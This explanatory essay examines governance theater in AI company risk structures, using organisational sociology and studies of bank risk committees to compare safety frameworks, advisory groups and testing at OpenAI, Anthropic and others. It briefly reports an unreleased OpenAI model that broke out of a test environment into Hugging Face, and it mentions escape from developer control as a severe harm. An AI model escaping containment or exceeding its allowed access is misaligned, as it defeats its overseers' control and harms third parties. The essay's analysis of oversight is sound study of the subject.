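# Governance theater and symbolic compliance in AI company risk structures

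## Risk structures in AI companies and the gap between paper and practice

Governance theater is oversight that looks like control to outsiders but does not change the decisions it covers. It can arise in any organization that manages risk through committees, officers and policies, and sociologists have studied the pattern since the 1970s. It matters at the companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, because they largely judge for themselves whether a model is safe enough to release. The severe harms covered by OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, include a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. A model might do this by, for example, helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping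 its developer's control.

### Rule, practice and result

Oversight has three stages, each meant to lead to the next. The first is a formal rule, such as a policy that staff must test every new model for dangerous abilities before release. The second is daily practice, which includes whether staff run the tests, how carefully they run them, and whether anyone waits for the results. The third is the outcome, which in this example is that nobody suffers serious harm from the model.

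Sociologists call it policy-practice decoupling when an organization adopts a rule but does not carry it out, and means-ends decoupling when staff carry out the rule but it does not achieve its purpose.

In the October 2024 entry of its public log of safety policy changes, Anthropic listed where it had fallen short in the policy's first year (Anthropic, 2026). It had promised to test its models every three months and finished the latest round three days late, a trivial lapse. Some of its tests also lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting the model try many times and keeping the best answer, so the scores could have understated what the models could do. Anthropic judged the risk minimal in every case. It responded to the late tests by lengthening the interval to six months, arguing that rushed tests are worse tests. That may well be right, but it also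 means that a company can close the gap between rule and practice by loosening the rule.

A ceremonial structure is a committee, office or policy that earns legitimacy by existing but does not change what the organization does. A substantive structure changes decisions, including some the organization would rather not change. This last condition matters because if a committee only asks for things nobody minds doing, it is hard to tell whether it has any effect.

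Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that in August 2026 OpenAI paused about two weeks of training and put its largest training run on hold. The company had concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "critical" level for hacking ability in its safety framework. It also required a new form of monitoring for its most capable training runs, which takes roughly 20 percent more computing. Yet by then one of its unreleased models, which OpenAI had not been monitoring, had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A company's risk structures can be substantive in some decisions and ceremonial in others, even within the same summer.

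Governance theater is defined by its effect alone, so people can take part in it without knowing. Suppose the members of a review committee read everything they receive and vote honestly, but the reports always arrive the night before a launch and the launch date never moves. The committee is theater, even though nobody has deceived anyone. For the same reason, a record of which launches changed is stronger evidence than a leaked email about an executive's motives. But a committee that has never vetoed a launch may still have an effect, because engineers who expect a hard review may fix problems before the reviewers see them.

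### Who decides what

The board safety committee is the most senior of the usual structures. This group of directors answers to the full board and supervises management on safety, much as an audit committee does on accounts. It judges whether the company's safety process is adequate and, where it has the power, whether a release may go ahead. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and the committee's authority over releases has grown since 2024. Management must also present material changes to the *Frontier Governance Framework* to this committee "for oversight", a weaker term than approval.

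Directors meet too seldom to read the test results for every model, so an internal advisory group does this work. At OpenAI, it is the Safety Advisory Group, a team of safety leaders from across the company. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, the group assesses whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, either "High" or the more dangerous "Critical", and whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level needs them during development as well. The group only makes recommendations, however. Leadership makes the final decision, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, so the group's members are employees advising their own superiors. They are also supposed to keep their recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still mitigating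 severe risks.

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*, most of which dates from 2023. It was still applying the framework on September 1, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Later that month, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It was still working on a framework to codify this.

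The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denied this, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Both sides agree that senior staff in separate teams now handle biological risk and cyber risk, and OpenAI added that they report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from two months earlier, lists a Head of Preparedness among the people who may propose changes to it, but it does not show how the company now divides the work.

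A named responsible officer addresses a different weakness. When a group shares a duty, each member can assume that someone else is attending to it. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, a post it promised in the first version of its safety policy in 2023, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on July 8. Under it, the officer, a member of staff, approves decisions to develop or deploy models, reviews major contracts and rules on what the policy means.

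Every three to six months, the company also publishes a Risk Report on its models. The officer and the chief executive together decide whether the report is adequate and what it means for deployment. After deciding, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects board members and has no financial stake in Anthropic. However, if the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that rivals' models pose much of the risk anyway, the board and the trust must approve the report.

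The published safety framework gives all these people criteria to apply. It sets out which model capabilities call for which tests, safeguards or pauses. METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, compared the policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine set conditions for halting a deployment and eight set conditions for halting development. Google DeepMind's framework, as it stood in December 2025, had "Critical Capability Levels", the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without protective measures. Some companies worded their policies much more firmly than others. Meta committed to stopping development if a model reached its critical threshold and the company could not mitigate the risk, while xAI described thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize".

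Who controls changes to a risk framework matters as much as its wording. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. OpenAI (2026) describes its *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach and its *Frontier Governance Framework* as an application of the relevant parts to specific regulatory obligations. The company's legal department oversees updates to the second framework.

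An internal reporting channel lets staff report that somebody has ignored the framework. The people who run it decide whether a breach took place and what the company should correct. At Anthropic, staff can report anonymously, either to the responsible officer or to at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint concerns the officer, at least one recipient must sit on the board. The board hears about all reports every quarter, including those the company could not substantiate. Without these provisions, the officer who approves releases would also judge complaints about those releases.

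Outside evaluators test models or check a company's reasoning. They answer to their own organizations but depend on the developer for access, and they can advise against a release but not prevent it. Anthropic must commission a full external review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model capable of automating AI research and the public version leaves out important information, or if the trust, which also approves the choice of reviewers, requests one. Separately, a third party checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its own procedures. This check covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so it cannot detect cases where Anthropic followed its procedures but they did not achieve their intended results. OpenAI has more discretion under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which says it "may solicit" the views of outside experts.

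Risk managers in many industries classify such bodies using the three lines model, promoted by the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional association. The first line is the operating teams, who build and sell the product and are responsible for its risks. The second is a risk function that sets standards and challenges the operating teams. The third is internal audit, which checks the other two and reports to the board so that managers cannot suppress its findings. In an AI company, the researchers and product teams are the first line, and a body such as the Safety Advisory Group belongs to the second. Anthropic's officer belongs to both, since the same person approves releases and oversees compliance. The third line is harder to identify. Anthropic promises regular internal reviews of how it implements its policy, but the policy doesn't specify who conducts them or whether those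 people are independent of the officer.

### An imaginary release

Suppose a company with all of these structures plans to launch a model on June 1, following roughly the steps in the *Preparedness Framework*.

In March the product team must decide whether the model needs a review at all. OpenAI reviews any deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks its existing safeguards do not address. It does not ordinarily require new safety measures for a model derived from an earlier one below the High level. If the product team describes the new model as a minor update and nobody refers the question to the advisory group, the company skips the review without anyone refusing to hold one. Staff may also have been using the model internally for weeks by then. Precautions that depend on a forecast of danger fail when the forecast is too low. Constantin reported that Jakub Pachocki,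 OpenAI's chief scientist, explained the missing monitoring in the Hugging Face case by saying that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

In this case the review does begin, and the testers ask for three weeks. Training overruns but the launch date doesn't move, so they get six days. They run the automated tests and drop the longer study with human experts. The advisory group may not be able to tell from the report that the company hurried the review, because a weak test and a weak model both produce low scores.

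One hacking test nevertheless exceeds the threshold that the company set in advance. OpenAI treats such a result as an indication and leaves the conclusion to "holistic judgment", reasonably, because tests can be faulty. But this also lets a group under pressure explain away a real warning. The next document covers safeguards. OpenAI expects most deployments to need few new ones, so staff can reuse much of the text written for the previous model. This saves time and does no harm until the new model can do something the old one could not.

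If a company's advisory group recommends a two-week delay, but executives release on schedule after a rival announces a launch for June 3, they have acted within their authority and ignored the review. At OpenAI, the group's decision and reasoning should at least remain on file, and employees may ask for a summary. The public would depend on the company's own account of why it went ahead.

The imaginary company's board safety committee receives a short presentation on May 29, after the executives have made their decision. The committee could object, but it has only three days and no test results of its own. Outside reviewers comment even later. Under Anthropic's current timetable, external reviewers receive a Risk Report within a week of its submission to the board and the trust, and the company asks for their comments within 30 days. Anthropic intends to work toward finishing external reviews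 before the board and the trust consider a report. The imaginary company has made no such change, and its reviewers' criticism appears at the end of June.

On June 4 an engineer notices that the testers used a version of the model from before the final round of training, and reports this through the internal channel. The report goes to the officer who signed off on the launch, who passes it to a colleague. On June 20 the colleague confirms the mistake and orders new tests. By then customers have been using the untested version for almost three weeks.

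## How organizations adopt rules they do not follow

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) argued that organizations adopt much of their formal structure, such as departments and procedures, because outsiders expect them to. Before the 1970s, most theories held that firms adopted this structure because it helped them coordinate complicated work, and that efficient firms outcompeted the rest. But researchers who watched organizations closely kept finding that staff broke the rules and did not carry out decisions.

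### Meyer and Rowan's argument

Meyer and Rowan argue that people come to see certain offices, professions and procedures as the rational way for an organization to pursue a goal, and that laws, courts and public opinion reinforce these beliefs. They call the beliefs "myths". A myth in this sense may be true, but people accept it without checking whether the structure improves results. For example, a company puts up No Smoking signs to avoid charges of negligence, whether or not anyone enforces them. Another pays for economic forecasts that nobody reads. The forecasts reassure investors, and if the plan fails, managers can cite them to show that they acted prudently.

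An organization that adopts the accepted structures gains legitimacy, which brings money and some protection from blame. Without those structures, it looks negligent even if its work is good.

However, these structures can get in the way of the work. A university that hires a Nobel laureate gains prestige but gets less teaching for its money. General rules also fit some cases badly, such as when the conventional treatment makes little sense for a particular patient. And because the rules come from different outsiders, they can contradict each other. For example, governments, school administrators and teachers may all claim to decide what a school teaches.

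Meyer and Rowan argue that organizations whose formal rules do not suit their work usually keep the rules and do the work differently, which is policy-practice decoupling. An organization that refused the rules would lose support, and one that followed them rigidly would cut itself off from outsiders it still has to deal with. Admitting that the rules do not suit the work would destroy the legitimacy they bring, and promising reform would concede that the present structure is inadequate. Under decoupling, managers delegate to professionals and do not inspect their work too closely. They keep goals vague and avoid collecting figures that could reveal failure, so a hospital reports how many patients it treated instead of how many it cured. Staff use personal arrangements to handle problems that the formal rules would only complicate.

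Inspection would expose the gap between rules and practice, but people avoid it because of a "logic of confidence". They assume that their colleagues are doing their jobs properly, and checking would imply that they are not. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies, trustees and government bodies also accept credentials at face value, because this is more stable than inspecting. Meyer and Rowan describe the resulting good faith as "in no way fraudulent", since people who believe in an organization often work hard behind the scenes to make it function. They take no position on whether decoupling is bad for society overall.

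The theory predicts more decoupling where an organization's survival depends on outside approval and outsiders cannot easily judge its output. What a school or research department produces, for example, is much harder to appraise than a car. The theory also predicts that organizations in the same field will look alike on paper but differ in practice. Applied to AI developers, it suggests that each company would face more outside pressure to make its product work than to make its safety rules work. Customers can quickly tell whether a model writes good code, but not whether it would help someone make a biological weapon.

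### Bonuses never granted and shares never bought

James Westphal and Edward Zajac, who study corporate governance, examined why two firms under the same pressure might respond differently, which Meyer and Rowan had not explained. They looked at large US companies in the 1980s, when investors were demanding that executives be more accountable to shareholders.

One popular response was the long-term incentive plan, which pays executives for meeting performance goals over three to six years. The plan puts an executive's pay at risk only once the board makes grants under it. Westphal and Zajac (1998), in *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, followed 408 companies and found 197 new plans between 1985 and 1991. The companies never announced any grants under 102 of those plans.

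They then compared each company's share returns with the returns expected without the announcement. In the two days around the mailing to shareholders, companies that made grants gained an extra 1.85 percent and companies that did not gained an extra 2.13 percent. Over roughly the following year, the extra gains were 1.59 and 1.96 percent, so investors had not corrected their first reaction. How a company justified its plan made more difference than whether it made grants. Among companies that made no grants, those that justified the plan as aligning executives' interests with shareholders' gained an extra 2.83 percent in the two days, against 1.37 percent for the others. Companies typically announced a plan and its first grants in the same document, so investors could have noticed that the grants were missing.

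Companies with a plan, whether or not they used it, were also less likely to appoint separate people as chief executive and board chair, or to increase the proportion of outside directors. Investors had wanted both reforms as checks on management. Besides failing at its own purpose, a structure that exists only on paper can therefore reduce the pressure to adopt one that would work.

*Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans* (Westphal and Zajac, 1994) found that unused incentive plans were more common at companies with powerful chief executives or poor past performance. Early adopters were more likely to want the plans' effects, while later adopters may have wanted the legitimacy the plans had gained by then.

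Westphal and Zajac (2001) found a similar pattern in share buybacks in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*. A buyback program authorizes a company to buy a stated number of its own shares but doesn't say when it must buy them. Buying the shares returns cash to shareholders that executives might otherwise spend on acquisitions or perks. The 412 companies in the study adopted 544 programs between September 1986 and December 1990, up from 148 in the previous five years. In an average year with a program in force, a company bought only 9 percent of the shares available under it.

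The researchers scored each chief executive's power over the board using four measures, including whether the chief executive also chaired the board and how many directors had joined during their tenure. Companies with more powerful chief executives bought slightly fewer shares. An increase of one standard deviation in power was associated with a drop of about 0.4 percentage points a year, from the average of 9 percent.

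Ties between boards had a larger effect. Companies that shared directors with several others bought back about 2 percentage points less a year if those others had bought back none of their authorized shares than if they had bought back all of them. Ties to companies with unused incentive plans also predicted fewer buybacks, and both effects were stronger where the chief executive was powerful. Westphal and Zajac conclude that executives learn from other boards that they can announce a policy without carrying it out. The study cannot fully rule out the possibility that companies with similar attitudes choose the same directors.

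*(When and How) Do Markets Learn?* (Kellogg Insight, 2008) reports Zajac and Westphal's finding that investors reacted negatively to buyback announcements until the mid-1980s and positively afterward, as prevailing ideas about good corporate practice shifted.

The finance professor David Ikenberry found that some companies announce buybacks they never plan to pursue, but that such cases are rare and most programs have sound economic motives, as Phys.org reported in *Some stock repurchase plans just empty promises* (2009). His finding is compatible with Westphal and Zajac's, because his concerns what companies intended and theirs concerns the shares companies bought. A company may announce a buyback sincerely and then find other uses for the money.

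Smaller organizations may fail to follow their plans for simpler reasons. Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012), in *Decoupling revisited*, interviewed the leaders of 200 randomly chosen nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area, about half of which had annual budgets below $200,000. Ninety-three of the nonprofits had a strategic plan or were writing their first. Some leaders had funders that required one, while others learned about planning from a consultant, a board member or a training course. The documents they called strategic plans varied enormously, as did their use. Some leaders became fervent believers, and others struggled or failed to put the plan into practice. Bromley and colleagues attribute unused plans to a lack of will or capacity, and treat means-ends decoupling as a separate problem.

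### Ethics staff in technology companies

Archival studies can count unused policies but show little about how a rule becomes ineffective inside a company. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies. They found little open hostility. Colleagues generally said they wanted to help, but ethics staff usually lacked the authority to require changes.

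Product launches were the main obstacle for ethics staff. Product managers controlled the time and money, and senior leaders set launch dates with investors' expectations in mind. Teams often consulted ethics staff only after training a model, when fixing a serious problem would delay the launch. Ethics staff had better experiences when they joined at the design stage. One former engineer said that sometimes no vice president would let the ethics team get in the way of someone else's launch.

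Companies judged teams on figures such as revenue and monthly users, and the benefits of ethics work were hard to express in those terms. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to find evidence that leaving harmful activity unchecked would cost more than limiting it. He never saw such evidence, so the company continued to favor engagement. When another interviewee recommended tools for measuring fairness, engineers asked whether the target was 80 or 85 percent, and often there was no clear answer.

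Frequent reorganizations disrupted whatever progress staff had made. One intern had three bosses in three months. Such changes especially hurt people without formal authority, who depend on knowing which manager will listen. Meyer and Rowan had predicted that people would rely on personal relationships where formal rules do not coordinate the work. Some ethics staff avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and presented their advice as a way to make a better product.

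One interview illustrates the logic of confidence. A director outside the ethics field said he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team because the company was "well-managed" and fairness problems rarely surfaced. Academics had repeatedly criticized the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

No procedure required anyone to stop a launch, so stopping one depended on somebody choosing to object. That person risked angering colleagues whose cooperation they needed, and promotions depended on launches and performance figures. One man who had started the AI ethics work at his company left because he expected to become a whistleblower without protection if a problem emerged near a launch. The pressure was often greater for people from marginalized backgrounds, who also tended to be the most committed to the work.

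A few participants, by contrast, said their companies required an impact assessment early in development and a committee's approval for any product classed as a "sensitive use". They mostly welcomed this. Required approval lets an employee raise a problem as part of the job instead of as a personal act of defiance.

The sample has limits. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, and many declined, some because of nondisclosure agreements. Those who agreed may have been unusually frustrated, although people with the most to lose may also have stayed silent. The companies each had at least about 6,000 employees, which excluded OpenAI and Anthropic because they were smaller at the time. Much of the work concerned fairness rather than catastrophic risk. The researchers also asked ten product managers at large technology firms about their companies' ethics teams. Of the six who replied,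 only one had heard of such a team.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of industry practitioners published up to August 2025. "Responsible AI" here covers fairness, privacy, safety and related concerns. Early studies often described a gap between company principles and daily work, with fairness testing left to individual enthusiasts. Studies since 2023 more often report specialized jobs, regular testing and internal review boards. At some companies, good documentation now counts toward employees' performance targets, but practitioners worry that documentation may become a compliance exercise.

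Red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, faces similar pressures. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study based on testers' experiences with generative AI, describes how resources and competing priorities affect the work. It also notes that companies have reason to keep the results private, since publishing them could damage their reputations. Outsiders then know that a company does red teaming but not what the testers found.

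### Lack of capacity or lack of time

Two explanations other than symbolic compliance could account for much of this evidence. Companies may want to follow their rules but lack the people, money or knowledge to do so, or they may need more time.

Lack of capacity doesn't explain Westphal and Zajac's results well. A large company doesn't need rare expertise to grant shares to its chief executive. In the buyback study, companies with more cash flow per share bought back a smaller proportion of the shares available, and companies with more debt bought back a larger proportion. If money had been the main constraint, the pattern should have been the opposite.

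Lack of capacity is a more plausible explanation in AI companies. More than 120 of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed found that practitioners lacked expertise or training, and some practitioners used fairness tools without understanding what they measured. More than 120 studies also found that companies gave this work low priority, so at least 80 reported both problems. The two are hard to separate because a company's capacity depends largely on what it chooses to fund. If it pays for a huge training run but not for a second safety reviewer, its shortage of reviewers is a result of its priorities.

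One organization's experience suggests that better tools may not be enough to get staff to follow responsible AI processes. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) draws on research inside a technology organization during part of 2023. The researchers had planned to improve its templates, checklists and audits, but found that the more pressing problem was practitioners' disconnect from the process and their resistance to it.

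The most direct test would be to give reviewers more people and time and see whether decisions change. If a company doubles its review staff and still launches over their objections, capacity was not the constraint. It would also help to compare cases where following the same rule is convenient for the company with cases where it is inconvenient. An overstretched team should miss some of both, whereas a company that treats the rule as ceremonial should follow it mainly when that is convenient. Anthropic's late tests in 2024 seem to reflect a shortage of time more than ceremony, since the company did complete them.

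If delay explains the gap, the gap should shrink as a rule gets older. It did not shrink with the incentive plans, because every company that made grants did so when it adopted the plan, and none of the others started later in the study period. The responsible AI research fits the delay explanation better, since reports of established practices have become more common. However, most of those studies interviewed different people at different companies, and some of the reported progress consists of new committees and policies, which could themselves be ceremonial. One study in the review interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023. They saw a broad shift toward taking AI ethics seriously, but this is evidence about attitudes rather than about which products changed.

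A better test would follow the same rule at the same company for several years, recording how often it applied, how often staff followed it and what the company spent or lost by following it. AI safety frameworks are difficult to test this way because companies rewrite them often. A company that replaces its framework every year or two can always say that the gap between policy and practice exists because staff have not yet had time to carry out the new policy.

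## How rules can be followed and still miss their purpose

Closer monitoring can make an organization follow its rules, but the rules may still not achieve their purpose. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell (2012) argue that researchers had concentrated on policies that organizations adopt but don't use, and had overlooked this gap. Bromley and Powell call it means-ends decoupling and consider it the more common and more consequential problem today.

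### What monitoring can check

Meyer and Rowan described outsiders who accepted credentials at face value. Since then, demands for accountability and transparency have grown and spread to new areas, from environmental protection to employee morale. An organization that must show evidence of following a policy cannot easily ignore it, so staff begin to carry it out.

Inspectors mostly check procedures, because those are usually what they can see. Nobody may notice that a procedure is useless if its results are hard to measure and people don't understand what causes them. A factory manager can judge a new maintenance routine by counting breakdowns before and after. A regulator can't judge precautions against rare disasters this way, because most companies will have no disaster whether or not their precautions work.

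Bromley and Powell predict that organizations that try to monitor work of this kind will develop more complex internal structures, keep reforming themselves, and divert resources from their core goals. The constant reform makes sense if nobody can tell from the results whether the last reform worked. AI companies often rewrite their safety frameworks, which fits this prediction, but they would also have to do so if every rule worked well, because the models change so quickly.

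*From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations* (Jabbouri, Schneckenberg and Truong, 2022) reviews the research that followed. In one of its examples, the UK police service introduced part-time working, but the number of part-time positions rose only slightly. In another, the partners in a research consortium put substantial resources into a joint project and still missed its goal. The second example shows a weakness of the concept, because research projects fail for many reasons. If every sincere failure counts as means-ends decoupling, the term explains very little. It is most useful where an organization keeps following a procedure, and takes credit for it, without evidence that the procedure works.

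### Strict rules against useful ones

Wijen (2014) argues in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields* that strict enforcement can make a rule less useful. If so, organizations can't solve the problem just by replacing useless procedures with better ones and enforcing those strictly. Wijen's examples are voluntary sustainability standards such as Fairtrade, which let producers carry a label if they meet social and environmental conditions.

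Wijen calls a field opaque if outsiders have trouble seeing what organizations do, what effects it has and how large those effects are. This happens when many causes interact, organizations in different places work in different ways, and much of their behavior is out of sight. A shopper can't tell from a banana whether the grower exploited workers. Some producers will therefore claim a fair-labor label without changing anything, and others will want to comply but not know how.

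The people who run a standard respond with detailed, uniform rules that an inspector can check. They reward compliance, penalize cheating, and teach everyone the same "best practices". This reduces cheating but suits the problem badly. A rule aimed at one cause may make another worse if many causes interact, and a uniform rule will be wrong in some places if local conditions differ. Producers who know a better solution may not be allowed to use it.

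Many standards ban child labor outright, for example. Small farmers told critics of Fairtrade that enforcing the ban could reduce a family's income and so make the children less likely to go to school. A farm could comply fully and leave its children worse off. Wijen suggests that in a very poor region, limiting children's hours and tasks and requiring the employer to provide some schooling might work better. But inspectors would find this much harder to check than a ban.

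Wijen thinks standard setters can reduce the trade-off but not remove it. They can study a rule's side effects before imposing it, select and train members who share the standard's goals and so need fewer detailed rules, and keep a few universal principles while adapting the rest to local conditions. The trade-off hardly arises in more transparent fields. For example, strict drug testing in athletics need not interfere with fair competition.

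This argument is theoretical, and the child labor case illustrates it but does not test it. Studies of the effects of sustainability standards have found mixed results, and Wijen suggests that opacity may be the reason. A test would compare similar standards that differ in strictness and measure both compliance and outcomes.

Haack and Schoeneborn (2014), in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, made two objections. First, they think "decoupling" now covers two unrelated things. An organization that ignores its own policy is managing its legitimacy, and outsiders can respond by withdrawing their approval, whereas a policy that doesn't work is a technical problem that calls for better design. Second, they argue that the two ideas rest on different assumptions. Saying that a rule misses its goal assumes the goal is fixed, but they argue that people often choose their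 goals according to the means they have.

Their second objection is that Wijen's account is static. A company may adopt a policy insincerely, promise in public to live up to it, and then find that critics hold it to the promise. They call such companies "morally entrapped". On this view, an unused policy can later become a working one, and a standard setter who accepts some empty compliance at first may get more real compliance in the end.

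The objection about terms matters mostly to theorists, as long as nobody confuses the two remedies. Firing an executive who ignores test results will not improve a bad test. The point about goals has practical consequences because people who set up a risk committee may disagree about what it is for. The second objection depends on how often entrapment happens, which Haack and Schoeneborn do not try to measure in their short commentary.

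### Risk officers and risk committees in banks

AI companies have borrowed the risk officer and the board risk committee from older industries, especially banking. Although Wijen counts financial stability among the opaque fields, banks are much easier to study than AI developers because they publish detailed accounts and their share prices provide a daily record of how much risk investors see in them.

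In *The Hazards of Expert Control*, Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) asked why US banks bought so many new and untested derivatives before the 2008 financial crisis. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as a share price or the chance that a borrower defaults. In the early 2000s, after a series of scandals, the federal government introduced rules meant to reduce risk-taking, and many banks responded by appointing a chief risk officer.

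The researchers examined the derivatives held by the 157 largest banks from 1995 to 2010. According to the University of Toronto, Pernell's employer when the study appeared, banks with a chief risk officer were substantially more likely to use the riskiest kinds, which were credit derivatives, swaps and privately traded options. They were no more likely to use futures and forwards, which are older and safer.

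Pernell and her colleagues propose two mechanisms. The first is that risk managers wanted to show their value. They had gained influence during the turbulent 1980s but lost it in the boom of the 1990s, when few people feared a catastrophe, so they began to present themselves as experts in maximizing "risk-adjusted returns", or profit relative to the risk taken. An officer with this aim has a reason to approve a dangerous trade if the expected profit is high enough. The second is moral licensing, in which people who have done something responsible feel freer to be careless afterward. Once a bank had a senior executive in charge of risk, other managers may have watched their own risks less closely.

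The study can't rule out that banks appointed risk officers because they planned to trade more derivatives. The findings on futures and forwards are some evidence against this, since a bank expanding its trading in general would probably have bought more of those too. It is harder to explain why many Canadian banks that also appointed chief risk officers before the crisis got into much less trouble with derivatives. Pernell has asked whether the Canadian officers had different aims, or whether chief executives and investors there controlled them better.

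Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, reached a more favorable conclusion about risk management in almost the same period. They collected data by hand from the filings of 72 bank holding companies, which together held 78 percent of the US banking system's assets at the end of 2007, and used it to build an index of how strong and independent each company's risk function was. The index reflects, among other things, the chief risk officer's importance within the company and how well the board oversaw risk.

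Their main measure was tail risk, the average loss on a company's shares over the worst 5 percent of trading days in a year. Companies that scored higher on the index before the crisis had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and higher profits relative to their assets during it. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was associated with lower tail risk in the next, even after the researchers allowed for permanent differences between companies.

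Cautious banks might choose both low risk and strong controls. Some of Ellul and Yerramilli's evidence supports this explanation. Banks with high tail risk in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk functions than others over the following decade, and they did not strengthen them any faster. Ellul and Yerramilli concluded from further tests that changes in a bank's appetite for risk could not explain the whole result, but they accept that the two explanations are very difficult to separate.

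The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee with an independent chair and at least one member experienced in risk management. Those with at least $50 billion also needed a chief risk officer. The Act came closer to an experiment because some banks already had these structures, while others adopted them to comply.

*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared the two groups before and after the change, and compared banks just above the $10 billion line with banks just below it. Risk fell across the industry after the law passed, but not because of the new committees and officers. The banks did mention risk more often in their annual reports, where the word appeared an average of 170 times in 2005 and 322 times in 2015.

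The researchers later extended the data to 2018 and ran 120 versions of the analysis, described in a 2023 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. The required structures were associated with significantly lower risk in 3 percent of the versions and significantly higher risk in 14 percent. The other 83 percent showed no significant effect. The versions use overlapping data, so the 14 percent is weak evidence that the law backfired. But if the committees had made banks much safer, far more than 3 percent of the versions should have shown significantly lower risk.

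*Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2026) also found no reduction in risk at banks that set up a committee because the law required it. Banks that had set one up voluntarily had smaller losses on their worst days, although their share prices moved more overall. Banks whose voluntary committees had more members with risk expertise also had fewer bad loans and earned more for the risk they took. The paper defined expertise generously, counting anyone with an MBA.

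The researchers also interviewed the chairs of 14 banks' risk committees. The chairs described active monitoring, including regular conversations with the chief risk officer without the chief executive present. They also said that regulatory matters took up about half of their meeting time, which fits Bromley and Powell's third prediction. Stulz and colleagues conclude that the committees are not rubber stamps. The interviews are weaker evidence than the financial data, because few chairs would describe their own committee as useless. The chairs also rated how often they disagreed with management about risk policy on a scale from 1 (never) to 5, and their average answer was 1.7.

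### Why the bank studies disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies compared different things. Pernell, Balasubramanyan and their colleagues looked at whether a bank had a risk officer or committee at all, while Ellul and Yerramilli used an index to measure how strong the risk function was. Balasubramanyan and colleagues point out that Ellul and Yerramilli defined the officer so broadly that every company in their sample had one by 2008. A bank could therefore have a risk officer and still score badly on the index. Together, the studies suggest that creating the post does little by itself, and that the officer's rank and independence may matter a great deal.

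Risk officers also understand their job in different ways. *Risk Management at Crunch Time*, a study of chief risk officers in banking, found that some wanted to be an influential expert voice in major business decisions, while others wanted to build risk measures into the way the bank judged performance. Neither is the same as trying to prevent the worst losses. Giving more power to an officer who aims to earn more from each unit of risk could increase the bank's exposure. This may explain how strong risk functions and risky derivatives spread in the same industry.

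The choice of outcome to measure also matters. Derivatives can reduce risk as well as add to it, so holding more of them doesn't necessarily mean losing more money. In the 2021 version of their paper, Stulz and colleagues argued that a risk committee can be valuable to shareholders without lowering risk. A board that trusts its risk figures may reasonably decide to take more risk. Congress, however, wanted a more stable financial system, and a committee could serve shareholders well while doing nothing for the public. Haack and Schoeneborn's point about contested goals applies here, because whether a risk committee has failed depends on whose purpose it was meant to serve.

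The voluntary committees had better results, but banks that wanted a committee probably differed from the others in ways that also affected risk. The results therefore don't show that voluntary committees work or that laws requiring committees are pointless. It is safer to conclude that a law can easily make a bank form a committee, but can much less easily give it the reasons other banks had for wanting one.

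### Safety tests without a known safe score

AI companies face the same difficulty with less data. Suppose a developer worries that its model could help someone make a biological weapon. Its staff write 200 questions about virology and decide that a score above 70 percent will trigger stronger safeguards. They test the right version of the model on time, and it scores 64 percent. An auditor could confirm that they followed the procedure exactly.

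The company would need to know much more to conclude that the model is safe. The questions might cover textbook facts and leave out the practical steps where most weapon-makers fail. The testers might not have drawn out the model's full ability. Even if they had, someone would still have to estimate how much more likely an attack becomes when millions of people can use a model that scores 64 percent. Nobody has a record of past attacks from which to calculate this, so the 70 percent line is a guess. For the same reason, a score of 75 percent would not prove that the model was dangerous.

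A company could get better evidence by asking beginners to carry out a harmless laboratory task that needs similar skills, and giving a random half of them access to the model. If the two groups did equally well, that would be more reassuring than an exam score. But the trial would take weeks instead of hours, and it would still be evidence about a harmless task. Hacking tests can come closer to the real danger, because testers can let a model attack a copy of real software and see whether it gets in. How far a test score can be trusted therefore depends on the type of harm, even when one framework covers every type.

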